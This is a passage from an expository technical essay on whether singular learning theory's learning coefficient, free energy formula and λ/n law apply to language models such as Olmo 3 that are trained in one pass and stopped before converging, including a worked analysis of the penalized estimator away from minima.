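# Bayesian learning theory and neural networks trained in one pass without converging

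## What the Bayesian theory assumes and how language models are trained

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students developed singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, over about two decades. It describes Bayesian inference in models where many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models, so other researchers have since taken it up as a possible theory of deep learning. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how plentiful good parameters are near a best one. Researchers now estimate it for language models, the networks that predict the next word or word fragment of a text.

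The estimates may not mean the same thing for language models as they do in the theory. Watanabe's theorems concern a probability distribution over parameters, computed from a fixed dataset, in the limit of infinite data. A language model is a single parameter setting that an optimizer reached after roughly one pass through the data, and its developers decided when to stop training based on their budget.

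### The posterior and the free energy

A model with d adjustable parameters, written w, assigns a probability to each example. The loss of w on an example is minus the logarithm of that probability. The population loss L(w) is the expected loss on a new example from the distribution that generates the data. The empirical loss L_n(w) is the average loss over a fixed set of n examples.

A Bayesian begins with a prior φ(w), a density that records which parameters are plausible before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that w assigns to the whole dataset. With losses defined as above, that probability is exp(−nL_n(w)). Rescaled so that it integrates to one, the product is the posterior. It belongs to a wider family, the Gibbs posteriors:

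p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w)

The inverse temperature β sets how heavily the data count. At β = 0 the distribution is just the prior, and at β = 1 it is the Bayesian posterior. As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the parameters that fit the data best.

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the integral that normalizes the posterior:

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The free energy F_n, computed over all parameters, is low when the model, including its prior, gave the data a high probability. F_n can also be computed over one neighbourhood in parameter space to compare it with others, because a neighbourhood's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F_n). If two neighbourhoods differ in free energy by 5, the one with lower free energy is favoured by odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1.

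### The learning coefficient

To say how F_n grows with n, one needs to know how much room there is near a minimum. Take a local minimum w* of the population loss and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a tolerance ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the local learning coefficient λ through the way this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero:

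V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive integer, equal to 1 in the simplest cases.

For the loss w² in one dimension, the loss is below the tolerance ε when |w| < ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For w⁴ the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The difference is large at small tolerances. Dividing ε by 10,000 shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second by only a factor of 10.

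The loss w₁²w₂², on the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1, is zero along both axes. It is below the tolerance ε where |w₁w₂| < √ε. In the quarter of the square where both coordinates are positive, every w₂ qualifies when w₁ is below √ε, which gives a strip of area √ε. For larger w₁, w₂ can be at most √ε/w₁, and integrating that bound from √ε to 1 adds ½√ε log(1/ε). The four quarters together give V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). The exponent of ε is 1/2 and the logarithm appears once, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A round bowl in two dimensions has λ = 1.

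In general, a minimum with positive curvature in all d directions has λ = d/2, and no minimum has a larger coefficient. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, interviewed in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, gives a simple intermediate case in which the loss has ten parameters but is a sum of only eight squares, so two directions are free and λ = 8/2 = 4. Counting directions this way fails when a direction is flatter than quadratic but not completely flat, as with w⁴, and λ must then be found from the volume definition.

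Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information is positive in every direction, and singular otherwise. For a model that fits the truth, the Fisher information is the curvature of L at its minimum. Neural networks are singular. For example, doubling the weights going into a rectified-linear unit and halving those going out leaves the network's output unchanged. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points to a less generic case: if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any value. The amount of this second kind of freedom depends on the solution, so λ can differ from one minimum to another in the same network.

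Lau and colleagues also interpret the coefficient λ in terms of bits. When m = 1, λ is the number of additional bits needed to specify a good parameter each time the tolerance halves. Unlike curvature, λ does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

### The free energy formula and the λ/n law

Watanabe's central result, for a neighbourhood of a minimum w* with coefficient λ and multiplicity m, is

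F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

Here is a rough derivation of the formula. If a parameter's loss is δ higher than that of w*, its weight in the integral is exp(−nδ) times that of w*. Only parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum therefore contribute much, and their volume is V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of that volume gives the second and third terms. This sketch assumes that the empirical and population losses have the same shape near w*. That is not quite true at finite n, and most of the difficulty of the real proof lies in handling the difference.

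The first term is the total loss of w* on the sample, and it grows in proportion to n. The second is the amount added by having to locate w* among all the parameters that the prior allowed, and it is smaller when λ is smaller. The third subtracts a little where zero sets cross. It is always minor, since even at n = 10¹² log log n is 3.3, while log n is 27.6. The last term contains everything that stays bounded as n grows, including the prior density near w*, the constant c and a random part that depends on the sample. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that the formula then reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models.

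Because the first term grows faster than the second, the neighbourhood that the posterior favours can change with n. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* that a simple but less accurate solution has the lower free energy when n is small, and that a more accurate solution with a higher λ does once n passes some critical value. Suppose that the second solution's loss is lower by 0.001 and its λ is higher by 10. The differences in the two leading terms cancel when n/log n = 10/0.001 = 10,000, or n ≈ 117,000 (own calculation). This example ignores the bounded terms, which could change the critical n considerably.

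The same coefficient controls prediction. A Bayesian predicts by averaging the model's predictions over the whole posterior, and the generalization error G_n is the gap (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true distribution and that average. To leading order its expected value is

E[G_n] = λ/n

which follows from the rate at which the free energy grows as examples are added. Levine states this law for a true distribution that the model can represent exactly. Nobody expects that of a language model and human text. The growth law for the free energy is more robust on this point: Watanabe showed in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) that a quantity computable by sampling has the same expansion as the free energy, even for a singular model that cannot represent the truth. Practical estimates of λ descend from that result; they measure how much the loss rises,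 on average, when a sampler wanders near a chosen parameter.

### How a language model is trained

A training step begins with a batch of text, split into tokens (words or word fragments). At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. The loss on the batch is the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the gradient g of this loss with respect to all d parameters, and the optimizer takes a small step to reduce the loss. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, uses the update w ← w − ηg, where w is the vector of parameters and η is the learning rate. Builders of language models mostly use a variant called AdamW, which rescales each coordinate of the step by a running estimate of its typical gradient size and also shrinks the weights slightly.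 The program then discards the batch and loads the next.

In one-pass training, every batch consists of new examples. If the batches are random draws from the data distribution, g is the gradient of the population loss L plus an error that averages to zero and depends on which examples are in the batch. Training many times on the same examples descends the empirical loss L_n instead.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI published the whole recipe for training them, so concrete numbers are available. The step counts below count each million tokens of batch size as 2²⁰ tokens.

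| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Tokens per batch | 4 million | 8 million |
| Steps (own calculation) | about 1.41 million | about 656,000 |
| Tokens per parameter (own calculation) | about 850 | about 170 |
| Peak learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Final learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The learning rate changes during training. In both runs it rises to its peak over the first 2,000 steps and then falls along a cosine curve to roughly a tenth of the peak. Another common schedule holds the rate steady for most of the run and lowers it at the end. *The COUNT* (2026), for example, lowers it linearly to zero over the last 10% of each interval at which the experimenters report results. Batch size can also change. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) includes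 a run with a batch-size warm-up, in which the number of tokens per step grows during training.

A single pass over a training mix can still include some documents several times. The Olmo 3 team trained the 7B model for one epoch on a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, but they assembled that mix from a larger pool and included higher-quality material more often.

The team ended both runs based on a token count. For the 7B model, they first planned a schedule of 5 trillion tokens and then stretched its second half to use up the epoch. For the 32B model, they planned a full epoch but stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, after roughly 44 days on 512 and later 1,024 processors. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows most clearly how freely the endpoint can be chosen. It retrained a smaller model of the previous Olmo generation, following the original learning-rate schedule for 90,000 steps and then lowering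 the rate to zero over the next 10,000. Training ended at 210 billion tokens, fewer than the original model had received, and produced a usable model whose benchmark results the paper calls reasonably competitive.

Pretraining is also only the first stage. The Olmo 3 models then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material with more mathematics and code, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens with long documents, and then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each change of data makes the population loss L a different function. The later stages also stop at a budget. When the team continued one reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days after the first release, the model improved further.

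### Four assumptions that the practice does not meet

Murfet points out that "learning" in Bayesian statistics means that the posterior changes as the sample grows, while in deep learning it means that an optimizer moves a single parameter vector. One may guess that the two processes are similar and investigate, but he says that no rigorous argument yet justifies treating them as similar. Levine likewise says that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not directly so for stochastic gradient descent. Applying the formulas to a run like that of Olmo 3 requires assuming a minimum to expand around, a fixed sample of size n, growth of n while d stays fixed, and sampling at equilibrium.

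The coefficient λ is defined at a local minimum of the loss L, but when training stops at a fixed budget, there is no reason for the gradient of L to be zero. The definition fails without a minimum. If the loss slopes in some direction at w, about half of a small ball around w has a lower loss than w itself, so the volume within tolerance stays near half the ball however small ε becomes, and the exponent is zero (own calculation). Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient exists only at minima, but they apply the estimator throughout training. They report that it gives stable values if a strong enough penalty (the localization strength γ) keeps the sampler close to the chosen parameter. Stable values do not establish which property of the landscape the estimator measures away from a minimum.

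The posterior also assumes a dataset of n examples, all of which enter L_n with equal weight and in no particular order. One can write down L_n for the Olmo 3 corpus after the fact, but no training step used it. Each step used the gradient of the loss on a few million tokens at the current parameters. The learning rate gave some batches more influence than others, and a different order of the same text would have led to a different final w. It is also unclear what counts as an example. The 7B model received 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 724 million sequences of 8,192 tokens, so log n is about 29.4 if the examples are tokens and about 20.4 if they are sequences (own calculation).

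All the formulas above describe the limit as n goes to infinity for a model with a fixed number of parameters d. In practice, builders increase data and parameters together, so scaling up does not approach this limit. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), for example, sets its budgets by the common yardstick of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model of 100 million parameters 2 billion tokens. Since λ is at most d/2, λ/n is at most 1/40 at that ratio, or 0.025 per token, for a model of any size (own calculation).

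As d grows, the O(1) term can also become too large to ignore. In the regular case the integral is Gaussian, and a direction with curvature h contributes ½ log(nh/2π) to the free energy. The formula keeps the ½ log n and puts ½ log(h/2π) in the O(1) term. This is harmless for ten parameters, but for seven billion the O(1) term is a sum of seven billion such contributions. If a typical curvature were 10⁻⁶, a value chosen only for illustration, each direction would contribute +14.7 through ½ log n at n = 5.93 trillion and −7.8 through the O(1) term, which would cancel more than half of the leading term (own calculation).

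Equilibrium is the assumption that would connect the optimizer to the posterior. Many copies of a training run, with different starting points and data orders, form a distribution over parameters at each moment. The distribution is at equilibrium when it no longer changes and no longer depends on where the copies started. Some noisy descent processes have a Gibbs posterior as their equilibrium. Levine gives the standard example, a diffusion that follows the gradient of nβL_n − log φ and receives Gaussian noise of fixed strength, equal in all directions. In language-model training, by contrast, the noise comes from the choice of batch and need not be equal in all directions. Its strength changes as the learning rate falls and the batch grows, so there is no single equilibrium for the run to settle into. The budget also determines when the run ends, whether or not the starting point still matters.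 Even a run that reached the posterior would produce only one draw from it, whereas λ/n is the error of a prediction averaged over the whole posterior.

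## Theory: the free energy around a parameter that is not a minimum

Researchers often get positive, repeatable estimates of λ at parameters where the gradient of the loss is not zero. These estimates either describe a minimum of some function other than the population loss, or measure something other than a learning coefficient.

### Why the formula needs a minimum

The coefficient λ is undefined at a parameter w where the gradient g is not zero. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) makes the need for a local minimum explicit by measuring volume only inside a neighbourhood where no parameter has a lower loss than the one at the centre.

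The integral in the free energy, by contrast, exists around any point. Lau and colleagues take it over a small ball, and one can work out how it grows with n when the loss slopes steadily across the ball (own calculation). Let r be the ball's radius. The integrand exp(−nL) is largest where the loss is lowest. That point lies on the edge of the ball, in the direction opposite to g, and the loss there is L(w) − r|g|. Moving inwards from it by a depth u raises the loss by |g|u, so only depths up to about 1/(n|g|) contribute much. The slice of the ball at depth u is itself a ball in the other d − 1 directions, with a radius of about √(2ru) and hence a volume proportional to u^((d−1)/2). Adding up the slices down to a depth of order 1/n gives a total proportional to n^(−(d+1)/2), so that

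F_n = n(L(w) − r|g|) + ((d+1)/2) log n + O(1)

The coefficient (d+1)/2 is larger than d/2, the most that any minimum can have, and it is the same for every model with d parameters. It comes from the ball's round shape. If we replace the ball with a cube whose sides lie along the parameter axes, the integral splits into one factor per coordinate. Each coordinate with a non-zero gradient contributes a factor of 1/n, so the coefficient of log n is the number of such coordinates, which can be anything from 1 to d. The leading term also depends on the region, because a larger ball includes points with lower loss.

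A saddle is a critical point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Although the gradient is zero there, the integral over a ball still concentrates on the edge, at the two points where the steepest downward direction leaves the ball. If the loss falls more steeply along one direction than along all the others, the coefficient is again (d+1)/2 (own calculation). A zero gradient is therefore not sufficient for the formula to hold.

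### What a quadratic penalty measures

In practice, researchers replace the hard edge of the ball with a quadratic penalty. They sample parameters from a localized Gibbs posterior,

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

and compute

λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

where E is the average over the samples. The reasoning behind the estimator is short. If the free energy at inverse temperature β grows as nβL_n(w*) + λ log(nβ), its derivative with respect to nβ is L_n(w*) + λ/(nβ). That derivative is also the average loss under the distribution, so solving for λ gives the formula. Nothing in the formula checks that w* is a minimum, and it returns a number wherever one applies it.

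For a quadratic loss the number is exact. Suppose that the loss around w* is a sum over directions i, each with a gradient component g_i and a curvature h_i, and ignore the difference between the empirical and population losses. The localized posterior is then Gaussian. In direction i its variance is 1/(nβh_i + γ), and its centre lies at −nβg_i/(nβh_i + γ), downhill from w*. Substituting the mean and the variance into the average loss gives (own calculation)

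λ̂ = Σ_i [ ½nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ) − (nβg_i)²(γ + ½nβh_i)/(nβh_i + γ)² ]

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives the equivalent expression for the average loss and writes the penalty as the width of a Gaussian.

The first term measures the contribution of curvature. In theory, every direction with positive curvature adds exactly ½ to λ, however small the curvature is. Here a direction adds nearly ½ only if its curvature h is well above γ/(nβ), and it adds ¼ when h = γ/(nβ). The second term measures the effect of the slope, which lets the sampler move to parameters with a lower loss than w*. This term is never positive if no direction has negative curvature.

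The two extremes of γ are easy to interpret. As γ goes to zero with all curvatures positive, each direction contributes ½ − nβg_i²/(2h_i). The quantity g_i²/(2h_i) is the drop in loss between w* and the bottom of the bowl along direction i, so the estimate equals the true coefficient minus nβ times the loss still to be gained. When γ is very large, the estimate approaches

(nβ/γ)(½ tr H − nβ|g|²)

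where tr H, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures. This is positive only if tr H exceeds 2nβ|g|², and changing γ within this range does not affect the sign. A strong penalty thus shrinks the estimate towards zero without curing a negative one.

This example uses a model with 1,000 directions, all with curvature h = 1, and sets nβ = 100. The coefficient at the minimum is 500. The table shows the estimate when the gradient is 0.1 in only one direction and when it is 0.1 in every direction (own calculation).

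| γ | Gradient 0.1 in one direction | Gradient 0.1 in every direction |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 499.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 454.0 | −41.3 |
| 100 | 249.6 | −125.0 |
| 1,000 | 45.4 | −41.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | −4.9 |

With one sloping direction and γ = 1,000, the estimate is about 45.4, less than a tenth of the coefficient. The slope lowers the estimate by only 0.09, and the penalty causes the rest of the shortfall. A sampler that follows the localized posterior would return about 45.4 every time, because a strong penalty also makes the distribution narrow and easy to sample. A stable positive estimate therefore doesn't show that the estimate is accurate or that the slope is negligible. If the gradient is 0.05 in every direction, the estimate is positive at every γ, but at γ = 1,000 it is 23.8, about half of what the same penalty gives at the minimum.

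A negative estimate is more informative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a study of networks trained to satisfy differential equations, points out that the sampler must then have spent much of its time at parameters with a lower loss than w*, so w* cannot be a minimum. However, the estimate need not be negative when w* is not a minimum, as the one-direction column shows.

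The penalty also makes the estimate depend on the choice of coordinates, so it loses one of the attractive properties of λ. Measuring every parameter in units twice as large multiplies each curvature by four. In the example with γ = 1,000 and no gradient, this raises the estimate from 45.5 to 142.9, while the coefficient stays at 500 (own calculation). Under a strong penalty, the estimator is close to a rescaled trace of the Hessian, which depends more on the size of the curvatures than on the number of curved directions.

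The quadratic case leaves out the singular minima for which the theory exists, and there the penalty can be hard to remove. Cai solves the loss w₁²w₂², whose coefficient is ½, with the penalty centred on the crossing point. When nβ is large compared with γ², the estimate is approximately

½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577)

At nβ = 10,000 and γ = ¼, the estimate is about 0.43. For it to reach 0.49, nβ/γ² would have to be about 3 × 10⁴² (own calculation). Convergence is this slow because the volume of low-loss parameters contains a logarithmic factor, which counts as a minor correction in the free energy formula.

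Cai also studies an estimator that Toru Imai proposed in 2019, (nβ)² Var[L_n(w)], which uses the variance of the loss instead of its mean. It needs no reference loss at w*, so it seems to suit unfinished training. At a minimum, both estimators approach λ as nβ grows. On a slope with no curvature, however, the mean-based estimate is −(nβ)²|g|²/γ and the variance-based one is +(nβ)²|g|²/γ. Because the variance-based estimate is always positive, it cannot reveal a slope by turning negative, as the mean-based one can. In the example with one sloping direction and γ = 1,000, the variance-based estimate is about 4.2, against 45.4 for the mean-based one and 500 for the coefficient (own calculation). A large gap between the two estimates is a sign that the penalty or the slope dominates. The effect of a slope can be large in real networks. In Cai's classifiers of handwritten digits, the mean-based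 estimate averaged about −3,161 after the first epoch and +373 after the hundredth.

### Saddles under the penalty

At a saddle, the quadratic approximation gives a finite integral only if γ exceeds nβ|h| in every downward direction. Otherwise the penalty grows no faster than the loss term falls, and the distribution cannot be normalized. Cai states this condition and notes that the true loss may still have a well-defined localized posterior when the condition fails, because a real loss does not decrease indefinitely. The sampler then leaves the region where the approximation holds, and the estimate depends on the loss further downhill.

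When γ is large enough, a downward direction contributes −½nβ|h|/(γ − nβ|h|) to the estimate, which is small for mild curvatures and becomes very negative as nβ|h| approaches γ. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 directions in the example have curvature −1 and the other 990 have curvature +1. At γ = 1,000 the estimate is 44.4, close to its value at a true minimum with the same penalty (own calculation). An estimate taken near a saddle with few downward directions therefore looks like one taken near a minimum.

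When training has not converged, it is common to raise γ until the estimates settle. This ensures that the sampler stays near w*, but the quadratic formula implies that it also moves the estimate away from λ. The formula does not rule out that the estimate is accurate for some other loss that has a minimum at w*.

### Modes of a sequence distribution

Hoogland and colleagues speculated about this possibility, and Chen and Murfet (2025) try to make it precise in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They replace the true distribution of the text with a simpler one that keeps the strong patterns and drops the weak ones. A network might have finished learning the simpler distribution even if it has not finished learning the true one.

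Their starting point is the probability q(y|x) that a context x of k tokens continues with a string y of l tokens. One can arrange these probabilities in a huge table with a column for each context and a row for each continuation. Singular value decomposition, a standard method of linear algebra, writes any table as a sum of simple tables, each the product of one pattern over columns and one pattern over rows:

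q(y|x) = Σ_α s_α v_α(x) u_α(y)

Each term α is a mode. The pattern v_α describes which contexts belong to the mode, u_α describes which continuations those contexts make more likely, and the singular value s_α gives the mode's size. Chen and Murfet weight each context by its frequency, so a pattern in rare contexts has a small singular value.

The simplest mode pairs a context x with a y that always follows x and follows nothing else. Its singular value s is the square root of the frequency of x, so a pair that makes up one in a million contexts has s = 0.001. Chen and Murfet also computed modes for the Pile, a large public collection of text. One of the largest modes for two-token contexts groups "in response", "in order" and "were subjected", which all tend to come before "to". Another links contexts inside an open bracket with the closing bracket.

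The effective distribution simplifies q by using only the modes larger than a chosen cutoff. It is the probability distribution closest to q, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those that the kept modes can express. The effective loss is the model's expected loss on data from this distribution.

Sometimes no probability distribution satisfies this definition (own calculation). In the example of the pair x and y, no other mode involves the context x. If the cutoff removes the pair's mode, every combination of the remaining modes gives each continuation of x a probability of zero, so the probabilities add up to zero instead of one. This seems fixable, for instance by giving x the continuations of an average context. The theorem that follows does not depend on such a fix, because its proof works for any two distributions that meet its conditions.

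### When the estimator cannot tell two distributions apart

The theorem compares two estimates of λ at the same parameter w*, one on true data and one on data from the effective distribution. It assumes that the gradients of the true and effective losses differ by less than a constant A, and the losses themselves by less than a constant B, throughout the region that the sampler visits.

The proof follows two samplers that start at the same point and receive the same random noise. At each step the difference in gradients, at most about A, pushes them apart, while the penalty pulls both towards w* and so towards each other. Curvature can amplify the gap between them. If M bounds how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move, the penalty wins when nβM < γ, and the gap then stays bounded for the whole run. Let Q bound how fast the loss changes with the parameters. For a constant step size,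 and leaving out terms that vanish as the batches and the sample grow, the two estimates differ by at most

nβQA/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

The inverse temperature β multiplies both terms, so at higher β, A and B must be smaller to keep the difference small, which requires keeping more modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that β controls resolution. At low β a sampler is sensitive only to the coarse patterns, and raising β brings in rarer ones. β plays a similar role in the localized quadratic formula, where the curvature a direction needs in order to count, γ/(nβ), falls as β rises.

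A toy case shows how the argument would treat a parameter that is not a minimum as if it were one. Suppose that a parameter a affects only the probability, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), that a model assigns to y after x, and that x makes up one in a million contexts. If y always follows x, the loss keeps falling as a grows, so it has no minimum at any finite a. At a = 0 the gradient is −5 × 10⁻⁷. If y followed x only half the time, a = 0 would be an exact minimum. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, the slope changes the estimate by less than 10⁻¹² (own calculation). The estimate at a = 0 is therefore practically the same for both sources of data, and for the second source a = 0 is a minimum.

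Whether real models resemble this case depends on the sum over many rare patterns. Chen and Murfet argue that a network has a limited capacity to memorize pairs and learns coarse distinctions before fine ones, so its gradient towards the weak modes should be small. To argue for the condition on the losses, they rely on long contexts and, at one point, treat all the dropped modes as isolated pairs. They present both arguments as motivation and don't prove either condition for a trained network.

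An example shows how strict the conditions are. In recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and Murfet used nβ = 10 and γ = 300, and they consider Q below 10 reasonable. With M = 15, chosen for illustration, the bound is 6.7A + 20B. This guarantees that the two estimates differ by at most 1 if, for example, A = 0.075 and B = 0.025 (own calculation). If dropping a one-in-a-million pair changed the loss by ten nats each time the pair occurred, 2,500 such pairs would be enough to bring B to 0.025. Human text surely contains more rare patterns than that, although dropping many of them would change the loss by less than ten nats, and some would already be learned.

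The condition nβM < γ creates a more serious difficulty. At the Pythia settings, it requires every curvature to stay below 30. Chen and Murfet could find no measured values for large transformers. The closest figure they cite is a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 150, for an image classifier with 270,000 parameters. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit to 120. But by the localized quadratic formula, a direction with curvature below γ/(nβ) contributes less than ¼ to the estimate, although it contributes ½ to λ. So wherever the theorem applies, the estimate at an ordinary quadratic minimum is less than half the true coefficient. For a direction with h = 1, the contribution is 0.016 at the Pythia settings and 0.004 after the suggested change (own calculation). The theorem shows that two estimates agree, but not that either is close to a learning coefficient.

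The theorem also does not establish that w* is a minimum of the effective loss. If it were, the effective gradient there would be zero, and the first condition would force the true gradient to be smaller than A. The argument therefore covers only parameters where the true loss is already nearly flat. For those, the quadratic formula explains stable estimates more simply. If no direction curves downwards, a gradient of size |g| lowers the estimate by at most (nβ|g|)²/γ, which is |g|²/3 at the Pythia settings. A gradient of size 1 would lower the estimate by at most a third of a unit, whether or not the weak modes of the data played a role (own calculation).

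Chen and Murfet acknowledge that they have not completely resolved why estimation works away from minima. They call it "*more* reasonable" that a trained parameter minimizes the effective loss than that it minimizes the true loss. They find modes in text but do not test the theorem on a trained model, and they leave tighter bounds on A and B to future work. The proof also requires larger mini-batches than samplers use in practice. A direct test would be to sample around the same checkpoint with the original data and with simplified data, then measure the gradient of both losses there. So far, the effective distribution is a coherent hypothesis about what the estimates describe.

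### An expansion around a moving state

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, give up the minimum from the beginning. They describe a network by the function that it computes and track the error e, the difference between the network's output and its target on every possible input. For squared loss and small gradient steps, the error obeys an exact equation,

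de/dt = −Me

The operator M determines how fast each component of the error shrinks. It depends on the current parameters, so it changes as the network learns. The framework adds noise of strength σ² and derives the distribution that the error would settle into if M stayed fixed. In this distribution, errors in components that M corrects slowly have high energy. The free energy of a function combines this energy with a term for how many parameter settings produce that function, weighted by how often training visits them.

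Zhang and colleagues expand this free energy to second order around the current state, which they state need not minimize it. Besides a constant, the result has three terms: the energy of the current error, the logarithm of the number of parameter settings that realize the current function, and (σ²/2) log det(M⁻¹ + B), where B is here the curvature of that logarithm. The third term measures the room for fluctuations and corresponds to the volume term in a Bayesian free energy. The local distribution in their theorem is centred on the current state. If the free energy being integrated still sloped there, completing the square would add a negative term, the squared slope divided by twice the curvature (own calculation, for one direction). This corresponds to the term that lowers λ̂ on a slope.

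The expansion shows that a local free energy can be useful without a minimum, but it does not extend Watanabe's formula to unfinished training, because it contains no sample size n and so no coefficient of log n corresponding to λ. It also still relies on a weaker equilibrium assumption. Zhang and colleagues note that training would sample the local distribution only if fluctuations settled faster than M and the current error changed. They assume noise of equal strength in all directions of function space, which training on fresh examples approximates when label noise outweighs the model's own error. Ordinary mini-batch noise does not have this form. They also keep the optimizer's settings fixed, including the learning rate, and leave out any memory of past gradients.

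Another way to avoid the problem is to replace the loss with a function that the current parameter does minimize. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the trained network and those of a nearby one. A network has zero divergence from itself, so its parameter is an exact minimum of this function at any stage of training. The volume of nearby parameters with almost the same behaviour is therefore well defined without a penalty to hold the sampler in place. This volume measures how many ways there are to implement the current function. It does not depend on the slope of the loss, so it cannot give the posterior odds between two neighbourhoods, which depend on how well the parameters in each fit the data.

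## Theory: what sample size means when each example is seen once

A Bayesian posterior depends on the whole dataset, but computing it requires only one pass through the examples. For each example, a Bayesian multiplies her current distribution over parameters by the probability of the example under each parameter value, rescales the product to integrate to one, and discards the example. After n examples she has exactly the posterior she would have computed from all n at once, whatever their order. Seeing each example once is therefore not in itself an objection to applying the theory to language models, but how much of the information in each example a gradient step retains is an open question.

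### The free energy as a running total

Let Z_n be the integral whose negative logarithm is the free energy F_n. It is the probability that the model and prior together give to the first n examples. Dividing Z_(n+1) by Z_n gives the probability of the next example given the earlier ones. Taking logarithms,

F_(n+1) − F_n = −log p(x_(n+1) | x_1, …, x_n)

The identity holds exactly for every n, in both regular and singular models. Since F_0 = 0, the free energy is the total loss of a Bayesian learner that predicts each example before seeing it.

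A Bayesian tosses a coin whose probability of heads, w, is unknown, and her prior treats all values of w alike. After k heads in n tosses, she gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss, so she only has to remember k and n. If the coin lands heads, heads, tails, she gives those outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4. Their product is 1/12, which is also the integral of w²(1 − w) from 0 to 1. The sequence tails, heads, heads has the same product, 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 (own calculation).

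The λ/n law follows by averaging over possible datasets. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, writes the averaged identity as

E[G_n] = E[F_(n+1)] − E[F_n] − S

where S is the entropy of the true distribution, the lowest loss that any predictor can reach. The free energy formula also holds in expectation, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* notes, with nL(w*) as its first term. One more example raises the first term by L(w*), which equals S if the model can represent the truth. It raises λ log n by λ log(1 + 1/n), or about λ/n, and log log n by about 1/(n log n). Hence

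E[G_n] ≈ λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n)

This subtraction is not quite a proof, because a bounded term can still change by more than 1/n from one n to the next. The free energy formula alone implies only that the errors of the first n predictions add up to λ log n plus smaller terms. Proving the law for each individual n requires a separate analysis of the posterior. The same identity holds for models that predict labels from inputs. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) works through it for Bayesian linear models, and *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) uses it for deep networks.

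In one-pass training, the direct counterpart of F_n is the sum over the run of the loss on each batch, measured before the optimizer updates on it. Each of these is a loss on unseen text, so their sum is comparable to the Bayesian's total. If the true distribution were drawn from the prior, no learner could have a lower expected total than the Bayesian (own calculation). The optimizer's excess over the Bayesian's total would then measure what it loses by retaining less of each example.

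### What a gradient step keeps

A Bayesian update uses the probability of the new example at every parameter setting, whereas a gradient step uses only the slope of the loss at the current setting w and stores the result in a single vector.

One pass can be enough to match a Bayesian learner, depending on the step size η. Suppose the examples scatter with variance 1 around an unknown mean and the loss is ½(w − x)², so each step is w ← w − η(w − x). If η is 1/i at the i-th example, w is always the average of the examples so far. Its expected excess loss after n examples is 1/(2n), which is λ/n for one regular parameter, so this learner matches the Bayesian one to leading order. If η stays at 0.01, each step shrinks the influence of all earlier examples by 1%. In the long run w is only as accurate as an average of 199 examples, and its expected excess loss is near 0.0025 whether after a thousand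 examples or a trillion (own calculation).

A network has no single memory length of this sort. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the influence of an old example in a direction with curvature h shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηh per step. At Olmo 3 7B's peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, that influence takes about 3,300 steps to fall by a factor of e if h = 1, and about 3.3 million steps, more than twice the length of the run, if h = 0.001 (own calculation). AdamW rescales the steps, so the real figures differ, and weight decay further limits memory. If we interpret the optimizer as a Bayesian filter, the filter's gain corresponds to η.

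### Four quantities that share the letter n

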